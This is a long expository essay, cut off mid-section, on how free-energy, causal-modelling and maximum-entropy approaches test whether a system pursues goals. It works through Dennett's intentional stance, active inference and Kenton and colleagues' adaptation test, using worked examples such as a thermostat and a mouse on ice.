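# Free-energy, causal and maximum-entropy tests of whether a system pursues goals

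## What it means to test for goals, and the ideas the tests use

A system is goal-directed if it acts so as to bring about some outcome. People attribute goals to colleagues, mice, companies and chess programs, and philosophers have long argued about when such attributions are literally true. More recently, researchers in neuroscience and artificial intelligence have tried to settle the question with formal tests, which take a model of a system or a record of what it did and return a yes, a no or a number. There are three main families of tests. Free-energy theorists look for a statistical boundary around a system and for behaviour that can be interpreted as inference. Causal modellers check whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers who use maximum-entropy methods measure how well a goal predicts what the system does.

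Much of the recent interest in testing for goals comes from AI safety. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Engineers usually train such systems by reinforcement learning, which scores actions with a numerical reward and adjusts the system until it scores well. But Levine notes that a system trained on a reward often does not pursue that reward in use, especially in surroundings unlike the training environment. Anyone who wants to know the system's goal therefore has to examine what training produced. This is a *policy*, meaning a rule, possibly random, by which a system turns what it observes into actions. A policy whose parameters no longer change is a *frozen policy*.

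### Some goal always fits

A search for goals in a policy cannot fail, because a utility function can always be built to fit the policy. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the system supposedly prefers. Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and presses twice. Its policy is to press A first, and then whichever button it did not press first. This policy maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to each press the policy would make at that point and 0 to any other press.

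| Presses | First press pays | Second press pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, then A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, then B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the machine's actual behaviour has a utility of 2. The machine maximises this utility function perfectly, and it does act as if it wanted to press A and then B.

The same argument applies to systems other than the machine. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* gives a general construction in which U(h, a) equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Any policy that always picks a definite action then scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum. (A policy that chooses at random needs a different utility function, one with the same value everywhere, so that all behaviour is equally good.) Shah was arguing against the idea that intelligence alone makes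 a system goal-directed. That idea relies on theorems which show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as though it were maximising expected utility. If every system behaves that way under some utility function, the theorems alone can't be used to distinguish goal-directed systems from others.

Consistency puts no limit on what a creature may care about, so the odd preferences this produces still count. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a creature that just twitches on the ground. Perhaps it wants to make exactly the right twitch at each moment of history, cares about how the whole universe unfolds and likes the version with these twitches, or is indifferent to everything. Someone who pays to get to Paris and then pays to get home has not made a mistake if they wanted a trip to Paris.

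Nobody could have written the utility function in the table before knowing the policy, so it adds no prediction. It is an example of *redescription*, which means stating behaviour in the language of goals or beliefs without adding a prediction that a plainer description lacks.

A natural fix is to let utility depend only on outcomes, not on the actions themselves, but this only partly solves the problem. Suppose a mouse can either get some cheese or miss it. It can prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it, or be indifferent. If the mouse knows where the cheese is and heads toward it on Monday but away from it on Tuesday, its behavior fits neither preference. It still fits indifference, but so would any other behavior. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence of a goal by itself, and whoever designs a test has to decide how much weight to give a good fit.

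### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic account of when it is useful to describe a thing as having goals, and most of the formal work borrows from it. *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies of prediction. From the physical stance, you work out what a thing will do from its constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it works as its makers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

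The strategy works on people nearly all the time, and on most other mammals. It also works on chess computers, where dozens of moves may be legal but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. The *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) calls such a system an intentional system "whatever its innards".

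Dennett anticipated this objection and illustrated it with a lectern. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the belief and desire to fit, which is also the fault with the two-button machine.

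A harder objection is that whether a system has beliefs may depend on who is predicting it. A good enough physicist could forecast a human being particle by particle and would gain nothing from talk of beliefs, so humans might count as believers only from the point of view of observers with limited brains. Dennett imagines Martians with this ability watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict every finger movement, but they miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have counted as the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it. On Dennett's view, observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works once they adopt it is an objective fact.

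The reply seems right about the pattern, but it isn't enough to turn the stance into a measurement. The lectern doesn't count as a believer because a plainer description works just as well. The Martians also have a description that works as well as talk of beliefs, but it is enormously long. The result therefore depends on which descriptions are compared and how complex each one is. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this dependence explicit. A falling stone could "want" to reach the ground, but that description would also have to explain why the stone follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics does more easily. For the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words.

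### Three things that pursuing a goal might mean

People who ask whether a system *genuinely* pursues a goal may mean any of three things, and much of the disagreement over the tests comes from switching between these meanings.

In one sense, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal **predicts** its behaviour better than rival descriptions do. Having a goal in this sense is a matter of degree. Dennett uses this sense, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explicitly adopts it on the grounds that we are justified in ascribing goals when doing so is useful for prediction.

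Another is **adaptation**: the system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that agents act for reasons. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different price if customers cared more about price and the firm found out. On this view, the evidence has to come from what a system would do if the world worked differently, because its behaviour in the world as it is might suit some outcome by accident.

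The last idea is **representation**, which means that something inside the system stands for the goal and drives its choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call research of this kind mechanistic, as opposed to behavioural. In one example they discuss, researchers trained classifiers on a network's internal activity to try to detect whether the network is goal-directed. Grace gives an example of why the inside might matter. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is chatting, while the other is deadlocked because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the street, but they will probably do different things later.

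A system can easily have a goal in one of these senses but not in the others. A goal may predict a system's behaviour well in every recorded situation without showing what the system would do if someone rewired its controls. Another system might cope with the rewiring through machinery in which nobody can find anything resembling a goal. A network could also carry a readable signal for where the cheese is without that signal affecting its output, so the representation has to drive the choices as well as exist. Dennett thinks it is beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour shows the pattern of belief and desire. He treats the idea that a matching pattern in the brain produces this behaviour as a separate empirical claim, which he finds likely in some version but by no means certain.

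Still, Dennett gives a reason to expect the senses to converge in complicated systems. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, because so little ties it to rooms and heat. If it could also see people shivering, knew some geography, and bought its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes, and its organisation would come to mirror one particular environment. This argument does not establish how closely any actual system mirrors its environment.

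### Probability and causes

The tests share a few mathematical ideas. Two things are *conditionally independent*, given a third, if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't help predict the other. Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal chance. A temperature sensor reads "low" 90% of the time in cold weather and 20% of the time in mild weather. A heater switch depends only on the reading, and is on 95% of the time when the reading is low and 5% of the time otherwise. The weather and the switch are related, since the switch is on 86% of the time in cold weather and 23% in mild. But when the reading is low, the switch is on 95% of the time in either weather, and when it isn't, 5% of the time in either weather. The switch is therefore conditionally independent of the weather given the reading, or in symbols, P(switch | reading, weather) = P(switch | reading). Free-energy theorists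 define the boundary of a system by a condition of this kind.

A *causal graph* shows such a set-up with arrows from causes to effects, here weather → reading → switch. The probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes: P(weather) × P(reading | weather) × P(switch | reading). An *intervention* sets one variable directly and leaves the other factors unchanged. Observing a low reading raises the probability of cold weather from 50% to 82%, but producing the low reading yourself by packing the sensor in ice leaves it at 50%. Levine's example is that seeing smoke is evidence of fire, whereas switching on a smoke machine need not be.

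An intervention can also change how a variable depends on its causes. A *mechanism variable* sets this dependence. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The squares are icy, so a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mechanism variables include how slippery the ice is and which rule the mouse follows. Pushing the mouse to the left once is an ordinary intervention. Changing the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 in every episode, so that the mouse can learn about it, is an intervention on a mechanism. Whether the mouse adapts, in the sense above, depends on how its rule responds.

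Comparing predictions requires a way to score them. One score is the forecaster's *surprise*, −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. An outcome given probability 1 scores 0 nats, and one given probability 1/2, such as heads on a fair coin, scores 0.69. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a forecaster who knows this gets 0.22 nats of surprise from heads and 1.61 from tails, for an average of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats. This average is the coin's *entropy*, and no forecaster who knows only the odds can get a lower average in the long run.

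*Cross-entropy* is the average surprise of a forecaster whose probabilities may be wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, which gives it an entropy of 0.50 nats. A forecaster who thinks the coin is fair averages 0.69 nats. One who is 99% sure of heads has a surprise of 0.01 on heads and 4.61 on tails, for an average of 0.93, which is worse than assuming the coin is fair. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, which is 0.19 nats for the forecaster who thinks the coin is fair. The same calculation can score a hypothesis about a policy's goal, with the policy in place of the coin and the hypothesis in place of the forecaster.

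### Decisions and rewards

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given only the present state and action, and a reward for what happens. Often a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. In a partially observable process, the agent cannot see the state itself and must rely on noisy observations. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. Kenton and colleagues' mouse problem is about the simplest example, with one decision and a reward of 1 for getting the cheese. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1), for an expected reward of 0.70. Going left gives 0.30, so the optimal policy is to go right.

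*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that many different rewards fit the same policy, a problem they call degeneracy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that more data of the same sort does not solve this, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Their solution applies to agents that deliberately keep some randomness in their choices, and it requires observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

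Uncertainty about a system's beliefs makes its goal even harder to infer. A mouse that goes left may want cheese and think that it is on the left, or may want to avoid cheese and think that it is on the right. Levine observes that without further assumptions nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour alone, even in principle. Most inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the system has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the older field's question of *which* goal a system is optimising from their own question of *to what extent* it is optimising one at all.

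### Five systems to compare

Five small systems put the tests on common ground.

- **A rock that happens to block a pipe.** Kenton and colleagues' example: it is exactly the right size, and so by accident it is optimal for reducing the flow of water.
- **A thermostat.** It turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. Levine imagines wiring its output to an air conditioner, after which every drop in temperature brings more cooling.
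- **A frozen policy that always goes right.** Training produced it in a world like the mouse's, where the cheese is usually on the right.
- **A frozen network that adjusts within an episode.** Its parameters stay fixed, but its internal activity carries a memory of what it has observed so far, so that after finding nothing on the right it can try the left.
- **A lookup table that copies that network's outputs.** For each possible sequence of observations it lists what the network would do. With two possible observations at each step and ten steps, that takes 2,046 rows.

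## The free-energy view of agents as bounded systems that seem to infer their own actions

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and two colleagues proposed the free energy principle in 2006 as an account of how the brain works. Friston and other collaborators, including Lancelot Da Costa, Maxwell Ramstead and Thomas Parr, have since extended it to anything with a boundary, from a cell to a person. Many theories in biology describe what a thing must do in order to exist. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) instead start from the assumption that a thing exists and work out what its dynamics must look like. They conclude that the inside of the thing will look as if it is making inferences about the outside, and that its actions will look as if they serve those inferences.

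They call the free-energy principle "(almost) tautological" and accept that nobody could falsify it as mathematics. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball but can be used to compute a particular ball's path. The free-energy principle's usefulness therefore depends on the models that people build with it.

### From a boundary to a belief

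The derivation begins with random motion. Write x for the full state of a system and its surroundings, including every relevant temperature, position and voltage. Then

dx/dt = f(x) + ω,

where f(x) is the *flow*, or the direction in which the state tends to move, and ω is random fluctuation. Think of a marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking. The flow carries the marble towards the bottom, the shaking knocks it about, and after a while the chance of finding it at any given spot stops changing. Friston and his co-authors are interested in systems that, like the marble, keep coming back to a characteristic set of states. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, then dropped the assumption of a settled long-run distribution and worked with the probabilities of whole paths. The most probable path is the one the system would follow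 if the fluctuations were zero throughout.

The next step is to sort the states into four groups according to what drives them.

| States | What drives them, apart from noise | In a single cell | In a room with a thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | External, sensory and active states | The surroundings | Room temperature |
| Sensory | External, sensory and active states | The surface membrane | The sensor reading |
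| Active | Sensory, active and internal states | Filaments under the membrane | The heater switch |
| Internal | Sensory, active and internal states | The rest of the interior | A relay between sensor and switch |

External and internal states never drive each other directly. If the random fluctuations in the four groups are also independent, then anyone who knows the history of the sensory and active states learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. In symbols, with η for external, s for sensory, a for active and μ for internal,

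p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) × p(μ | s, a).

The sensory and active states together form a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. (Critics dispute how much such a boundary can explain, and some algorithms search for these boundaries in recorded data.) Friston and colleagues point out that the account so far treats the inside and outside alike, so one could swap the labels and say that the surroundings track the system.

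Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over what is outside. If different blanket states have different most likely internal states, each of those internal states can label one distribution, and so be treated as a belief about what is outside. In the earlier weather sensor example, suppose a relay is usually closed when the reading is low and usually open otherwise. A low reading means an 82% chance of cold weather, and any other reading means an 11% chance, so we can treat "closed" as standing for "82% likely to be cold" and "open" as standing for "11% likely to be cold". A relay that had jammed shut could not represent these two probabilities, because it would be closed whatever the reading.

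The free-energy theorists write this as q(η) = p(η | s, a), where the internal state picks out q. They call q a *Bayesian belief*, by which they mean a probability distribution over external states. They acknowledge that this definition is a stipulation, and it doesn't require the relay to know anything about the weather.

### Surprise plus error

*Variational free energy* is an upper bound on how improbable a system's sensory or blanket states are, equal to that improbability plus the error of an approximate belief. The name comes from physics, but the quantity isn't an amount of physical energy. In the simplest case, where the only thing to explain is a sensory state s,

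F = −ln p(s) + D(q(η) ‖ p(η | s)).

The first term is the surprise of the sensory state. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate belief q and the exact one, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The full version includes active and internal states alongside s.

A low reading from the weather sensor has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so its surprise is 0.60 nats. The table shows the free energy of three beliefs after a low reading.

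| Belief that it is cold | Surprise | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores the reading) | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 82% (exact) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 99% (overconfident) | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Changing the belief affects only the divergence, because the reading has already happened and its surprise is fixed. The belief with the lowest free energy is therefore the correct one. Statisticians use free energy because in many problems the exact belief takes too much computation to find, but they can adjust an approximate one to lower F.

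The same total is also the sum of *complexity*, which is how far the belief has moved from the starting assumption, and *inaccuracy*, which is how badly the belief predicts the reading. Moving from 50% to 82% adds 0.22 nats of complexity but removes 0.48 of inaccuracy, so the total falls. Moving on to 99% removes another 0.26 of inaccuracy but adds 0.42 of complexity, so the total rises.

A statistician starts with a wrong belief and reduces its divergence from the exact distribution. In the derivation for physical systems, q equals the exact distribution by definition, so the divergence is always zero and free energy equals surprise. Friston and colleagues themselves ask whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They reply that for a system that only senses, the equations for the most probable internal path are the same as those of a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering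 method for tracking a moving object, such as an aircraft, from noisy measurements. The match relies on an approximation that is exact for linear dynamics and good over short periods for other dynamics. This result makes the inferential description more than a loose metaphor, but it shows only that the two sets of equations agree.

In a large enough system, the random fluctuations nearly average out, and the system follows a path close to the most probable one. Given the sensory states, the external states then have no further influence on the internal and active states, so both groups move as if to lower free energy. Internal states cannot change what the system senses, so they look as if they are fitting a belief to the sensations. Active states can, so they look as if they are bringing the sensations into line with the belief. For example, someone who feels too hot can conclude that it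 is a hot day or move into the shade.

In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues consider whether minimising free energy explains what goes on inside a system or only describes it. They answer that, since nobody can observe the internal states without breaking through the blanket, one can only say that it "looks as if" the inside is inferring the outside. They also cite the complete class theorem from statistics. Given any behaviour and any preferences, there are some prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. Just as one can choose a utility function to fit any policy, one can therefore hold the preferences fixed and choose beliefs to fit the behaviour.

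Friston and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether such a description is true of a system's internal states. That seems too strong for artificial systems. An engineer can read every activation in a trained network, so its internal states are not private, although they aren't labelled as beliefs.

### Costs, information and where preferences come from

Variational free energy scores the present. *Expected free energy* is a score for future courses of action that adds expected cost and subtracts expected information gain. If a now stands for a whole course of action,

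G(a) = E[−ln p(s)] − E[D(p(η | s, a) ‖ p(η | a))],

where both averages run over the sensations that the course of action would bring. The first term is the expected cost. The second is the expected information gain, which measures how far those sensations would shift the belief about what is outside. For a system with negligible noise, the derivation makes G(a) equal to the surprise of the course of action itself. A course that scores one nat lower is therefore about 2.7 times as probable, an exponential rule much like the one that maximum-entropy researchers use for a policy that favours better actions without always taking them.

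The free-energy view treats a system as preferring sensations with low surprise, which are the ones it has often. Suppose a working thermostat keeps a room warm enough that the sensor reads "low" only 5% of the time. A low reading then has a surprise of 3.00 nats, and any other reading has a surprise of 0.05. On the free-energy view, this difference is the thermostat's preference for warmth. To be a certain kind of thing is to keep returning to certain states, so those states characterise the thing, and an observer can describe it as preferring them.

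Under this definition, a preference depends on both the system and its surroundings. If someone rewires the thermostat to an air conditioner, as in Levine's example, the sensor soon reads "low" nearly all the time, so the same relay with the same rule now counts as preferring the cold. A causal modeller would say that the rewired thermostat had failed to adapt, whereas a free-energy theorist who followed the definition strictly would have to say that it had acquired a new goal and was meeting it.

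The information term distinguishes this score from one based only on preferences. In one simulation, Friston's group removed all preferences, leaving only information gain. The simulated agent could see a small patch of a picture at a time and had three hypotheses about it: an upright face, an inverted face or a rotated one. Over eight eye movements, it looked wherever a glance would best distinguish the hypotheses, and became confident that the face was upright. Like people, it also avoided looking straight back at a place it had just seen, because a second look would have taught it little.

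*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how the two terms work together with a T-shaped maze. One of the top arms pays $1,000, the other takes $1,000 away, and a coloured cue at the bottom shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle, doesn't know which arm pays, and has two moves. To compare the possible first moves numerically, suppose the agent's preferences assign a probability of 90% to finding the money, 0.01% to the loss, and about 3.3% to each of the three neutral observations (the middle, a blue cue and a green cue).

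| First move | Expected cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Go to the cue | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Try one of the arms | 4.7 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

Seeing the cue is no more pleasant than staying put, but it settles a fifty-fifty question, which gives the agent ln 2, or 0.7 nats, of information. Trying an arm settles the question too, but carries an even chance of seeing the loss, which the agent's preferences penalize heavily. The agent therefore does best to go to the cue. With different preferences, it might not. If they gave the loss a probability of 1%, trying an arm would score 1.7 against 2.8 for the cue, and the agent would try an arm because lower scores are better.

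The same score also splits into *risk* and *ambiguity*. Risk is how far the predicted course of events departs from the preferred one, and ambiguity is how poorly the observations would reveal what is going on. Da Costa and co-authors illustrate ambiguity with a person who loses their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where they can at least tell whether the keys are there.

### Inert, conservative and strange

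A great many things have boundaries, so a theory of agency needs more than the Markov blanket. In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues call any system that passes the steps above a *particle*, whatever its size, and then draw three distinctions among particles.

An *inert* particle, unlike an *active* one, has no active states. Nothing inside an inert particle affects the outside, so no observer could find evidence that it was inferring anything. Their example is the interior of a black hole. They argue that this blocks panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind, because claims about inference can only concern active particles.

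Random fluctuations affect a *dissipative* particle but are negligible for a *conservative* one. The difference is usually size, since the fluctuations of single molecules average out over a body made of enormous numbers of them. The expected free energy result holds only for conservative particles, because its proof uses the absence of noise to cancel several terms. The theorists begin to speak of purpose with conservative particles, because such a particle looks as if it is seeking out preferred sensations and trying to resolve uncertainty. But they accept that almost any large object might qualify, so the distinction is of little use for identifying agents.

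The last distinction is between *ordinary* and *strange* particles. In a strange particle, actions affect internal states only through the senses, so the system can be described as inferring its own actions. In the equations, a no longer directly drives μ. The system's actions and the outside world are then both hidden causes of what it senses, so the belief its internal states encode changes from p(η | s, a) to p(η, a | s).

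Friston and his co-authors illustrate this with a fish. An observer sees the fish hunting for food. In the description that fits its internal states, the fish believes that the water carries it along in a way that happens to deliver food to its mouth. It expects to be fed, and its muscles make this come true by cancelling any mismatch between what it expects and what it senses. They add that a fish could still learn which internal signals go with which results and so discover that it has some control.

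One of their simulations shows how a false belief can function as a goal. An arm has joints that obey Newton's laws, but its internal model leaves out those laws. The model instead assumes that an invisible point, which does not exist, is pulling the finger from place to place in a sequence generated by equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. It predicts the joint sensations that this pull would produce, and the active states apply whatever forces produce those sensations. As a result, the finger traces out something that looks like handwriting. An observer would say the arm was trying to write, but the system contains only predictions based on an imaginary point and a mechanism that makes those predictions accurate.

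This is the most distinctive idea in the free-energy view, and it gives a criterion that can be checked by seeing whether a system's wiring feeds its actions directly into its internal states. But the wiring condition is easy to meet. In an ordinary thermostat, the heater affects the relay only by warming the room and changing the sensor reading, so the thermostat's wiring makes it "strange" in the theory's sense. The theorists seem untroubled by such cases. They call a thermostat's behaviour "sentient" in a trivially weak sense, meaning only that it rests on inference. They still need a way to say how much more a fish or a person is doing.

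### How far ahead the model reaches

Friston and colleagues suggest that the depth of model needed to describe a system may distinguish different kinds of system, and their best candidate for measuring depth is how far ahead in time the model extends. A model that covers only the present moment supports reflexes, such as turning on a heater when the room is cold. A model that covers the consequences of actions supports planning. They contrast a bacterium swimming along a chemical gradient, whose model need only extend a moment ahead, with creatures whose curiosity requires a much longer horizon. In biology, correcting a disturbance after it has happened is called *homeostasis*, and acting before it happens is called *allostasis*.

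In 2024, free-energy theorists developed this suggestion into a way of grading goal-directedness. A system like a cup of tea cooling to room temperature ranks at the bottom. It reliably reaches an end state and can be described as reducing a difference, but that description doesn't involve expectations about the future. Evolution also ranks near the bottom, despite its elaborate results, because selection works on the variants that exist now and does not compare futures. The person who drinks the tea ranks at the top. She can take a small sip to find out how hot it is, weighing the risk of a burnt tongue against the value of knowing, and add milk if she needs to. Only a system of this kind has goals in the sense of intended future states that may or may not come about, whereas the weather ends up in certain states without intending any of them.

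The grading puts the cases in a sensible order and answers the complaint that free-energy theorists see agents everywhere. They can grant that tea and tea drinkers both minimise variational free energy, but reserve agency for those that also seem to choose by expected free energy. It is less clear whether the grading gives a measurement. A planner programmed to look ten moves ahead has a depth of ten, and one can find that number in the code. For an animal or a trained network, somebody has to decide how deep a model is needed to account for the behaviour, and a reflex well tuned by evolution or training can resemble foresight. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn may have a model of winter or may just respond to shorter days.

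### Describing a system and building one

The free energy principle describes a system using the probabilities that its own dynamics produce, without requiring anyone to find a model inside it. Engineers and modellers use the term *active inference* for a method of building systems. A designer writes down a model of how the world works and a set of preferences, and a computer then chooses actions by calculating free energies. The beliefs and preferences are explicit quantities in the program. Applying a particular model of this kind to a particular creature gives predictions that can turn out to be wrong, and Friston and colleagues hold that this is where their approach can be tested.

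Under the free-energy principle, a system's preferences are the states it typically occupies, so a mouse that never finds cheese would count as preferring to go without it. A designer can instead give a simulated mouse a strong preference for cheese and put it in a maze where it always fails to find any. This second notion of preference is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a goal. The principle and the designers also treat noise differently. For a conservative particle, the ambiguity term is minimal by definition, so it adds nothing to the description. Designers still include it because it makes their agents seek out situations in which they can see what is happening.

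Da Costa and colleagues give the method in its most general form. They assume that the agent and its environment follow some random process, that the possible paths are countable, and that the agent is *precise*, meaning that a detailed enough account of the environment would determine everything the agent does. At each moment, the constructed agent uses its history to work out what it would prefer to happen next. For every possible sequence of future actions, it predicts what would follow and computes the expected free energy. It then takes the most probable next action, which is the one favoured by sequences with low expected free energy.

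Da Costa and co-authors compare three agents in the T-shaped maze. The active inference agent visits the cue and then collects $1,000 for certain. For an agent that maximises expected reward, every first move has an average reward of $0, so it picks at random and stays uselessly in the middle a quarter of the time. An agent that maximises reward plus information gain always leaves the middle, but has no reason to choose the cue over an arm. It is equally likely to end up with $2,000, $1,000 or nothing. They conclude that an active inference agent values information and avoids risk without anyone adding these features by hand, and that its behaviour matches what most people do.

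The comparison is rather unfair to the reward maximiser, which seems to consider one move at a time. If it planned both moves, it would work out that leaving the middle is worth $1,000 on average and staying is worth nothing, so it would always leave. The remaining difference is attitude to risk, which is easy to change. According to the paper, charging $1 for standing in the middle and counting the loss as $1,001 makes the reward maximiser behave exactly like the active inference agent. The paper's objection is that tuning rewards like this is arbitrary and becomes impractical in complicated environments. That is a fair point about engineering, but someone trying to identify an agent from outside still can't treat a trip to the cue as evidence of active inference in particular.

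Da Costa and co-authors also claim that the framework is universal, meaning that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves identically to an active inference agent with *some* implicit predictions and preferences. They present this as a strength because it lets researchers translate different algorithms into one language and compare their assumptions. But it makes the framework a weak test for goals, for the same reason that Shah's utility function was. The translation becomes informative only when researchers restrict the models they will use, for instance by requiring one simple set of preferences to account for behaviour in many different mazes.

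### A checklist for artificial agents

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston (2026), propose in *Active Inference* using the framework to assess AI systems. They think the usual definitions of an AI agent, which emphasise autonomy and goal-directedness, leave out too much, and they replace them with three requirements drawn from the philosophy of action, particularly Donald Davidson's. The system must be intentional, meaning that it acts on beliefs and desires; rational, meaning that it chooses actions that follow from its understanding of the world; and explainable, meaning that an observer can trace what it did to the internal states that caused it. Somebody who turns on the light to get to the fridge, because they are hungry and believe the fridge is in the kitchen, meets all three.

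Each requirement has a counterpart in an active inference program. The beliefs are the program's probabilities for the hidden state of the world, and the desires are the probabilities it assigns in advance to the observations it favours. Rationality is choosing the course of action with the lowest expected free energy. The explanation is the record of the calculation, including the updated beliefs, the scored options and the resulting action, which an observer can inspect.

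Wilson and co-authors take their method from *computational phenotyping* in psychiatry, where researchers build a simulated patient, adjust its parameters until it reproduces the symptoms of a disorder, and treat those parameters as a hypothesis about the cause. Wilson and co-authors apply a similar method to agency, using a version of the T-shaped maze. They alter the structure of the agent's model to produce variants with no agency, an intermediate amount and a high amount, and tell them apart with a measure called *empowerment*. This is the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it will observe next. If three actions lead reliably to three different observations, empowerment is ln 3, or 1.1 nats. If all three lead to the same observation, it is zero. For governance, they conclude that outside restrictions become less effective as agents get better at seeking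 information for themselves, and that the controls that still work are those that adjust the agent's preferences.

The checklist is a good specification for building agents that people can audit, because a regulator who wants to know why such an agent acted can look up the belief and the preference responsible. It is more doubtful as a test. Wilson and colleagues say that rationality is guaranteed given the agent's model, so any odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions. An active inference agent therefore can't fail the second requirement, whatever it does.

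They intend the method for AI systems in general, including those not built on active inference. Most trained networks have no part labelled "preferences", so an assessor would have to fit an active inference model to the network from outside, choosing the model's beliefs and preferences together. As with the mouse that goes left, behaviour alone would not determine both.

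## The causal view of agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues formally define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. The definition builds on how causal modellers run experiments. They change what a system's actions lead to, give it a chance to learn of the change, and check whether it starts to act differently. Observation alone is not enough, because a mouse that goes left may be seeking the cheese or avoiding it, and fitting a more elaborate model to the same behaviour would not show which.

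A rock that happens to block a pipe shows why agents are defined by how they would adapt if their actions had other effects. Nothing in the rock's present behaviour distinguishes it from a well-chosen plug. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and let the water past, so its fit is an accident.

Orseau, McGill and Legg had already proposed a formal test based on how much a goal shortens the description of what a system does. Kenton and colleagues see two problems with it. It considers only actual behaviour, so it may count the rock as an agent. And if a system makes a single choice between two actions, the description of its policy is already too short for a goal to shorten. The adaptation test still works in that case, because even a single choice can change when its consequences do.

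The definition also separates the effects a system is trying to produce from its side effects. A mouse on its way to some cheese leaves footprints in the frost. It would change its route if the cheese moved, but not if the frost stopped taking prints. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose adaptation as a test of which effects a system's behaviour is directed at, as well as of whether the system is an agent. Their notion of agency is deliberately weak and doesn't require planning or self-awareness.

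### The mouse on ice

In the mouse's three-square world, let p be the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right finds the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and going left finds it the rest of the time.

| Mouse goes where it chose (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Going right finds it | Going left finds it |
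|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

The top row is the original problem, where the best policy is to go right. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left swaps the two figures, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left. If the ice instead becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, as in the third row, a mouse that learns this will also go left. It has to head *away* from the cheese to get it, which is hard to explain as a habit of walking towards the smell. If either probability is exactly 50%, the direction makes no difference.

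The mouse has to learn of the change. If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese once and the mouse goes right as usual, the experimenter learns almost nothing about whether the mouse wants cheese, because the mouse didn't know the cheese had moved.

### Interventions before and after the mouse settles on a rule
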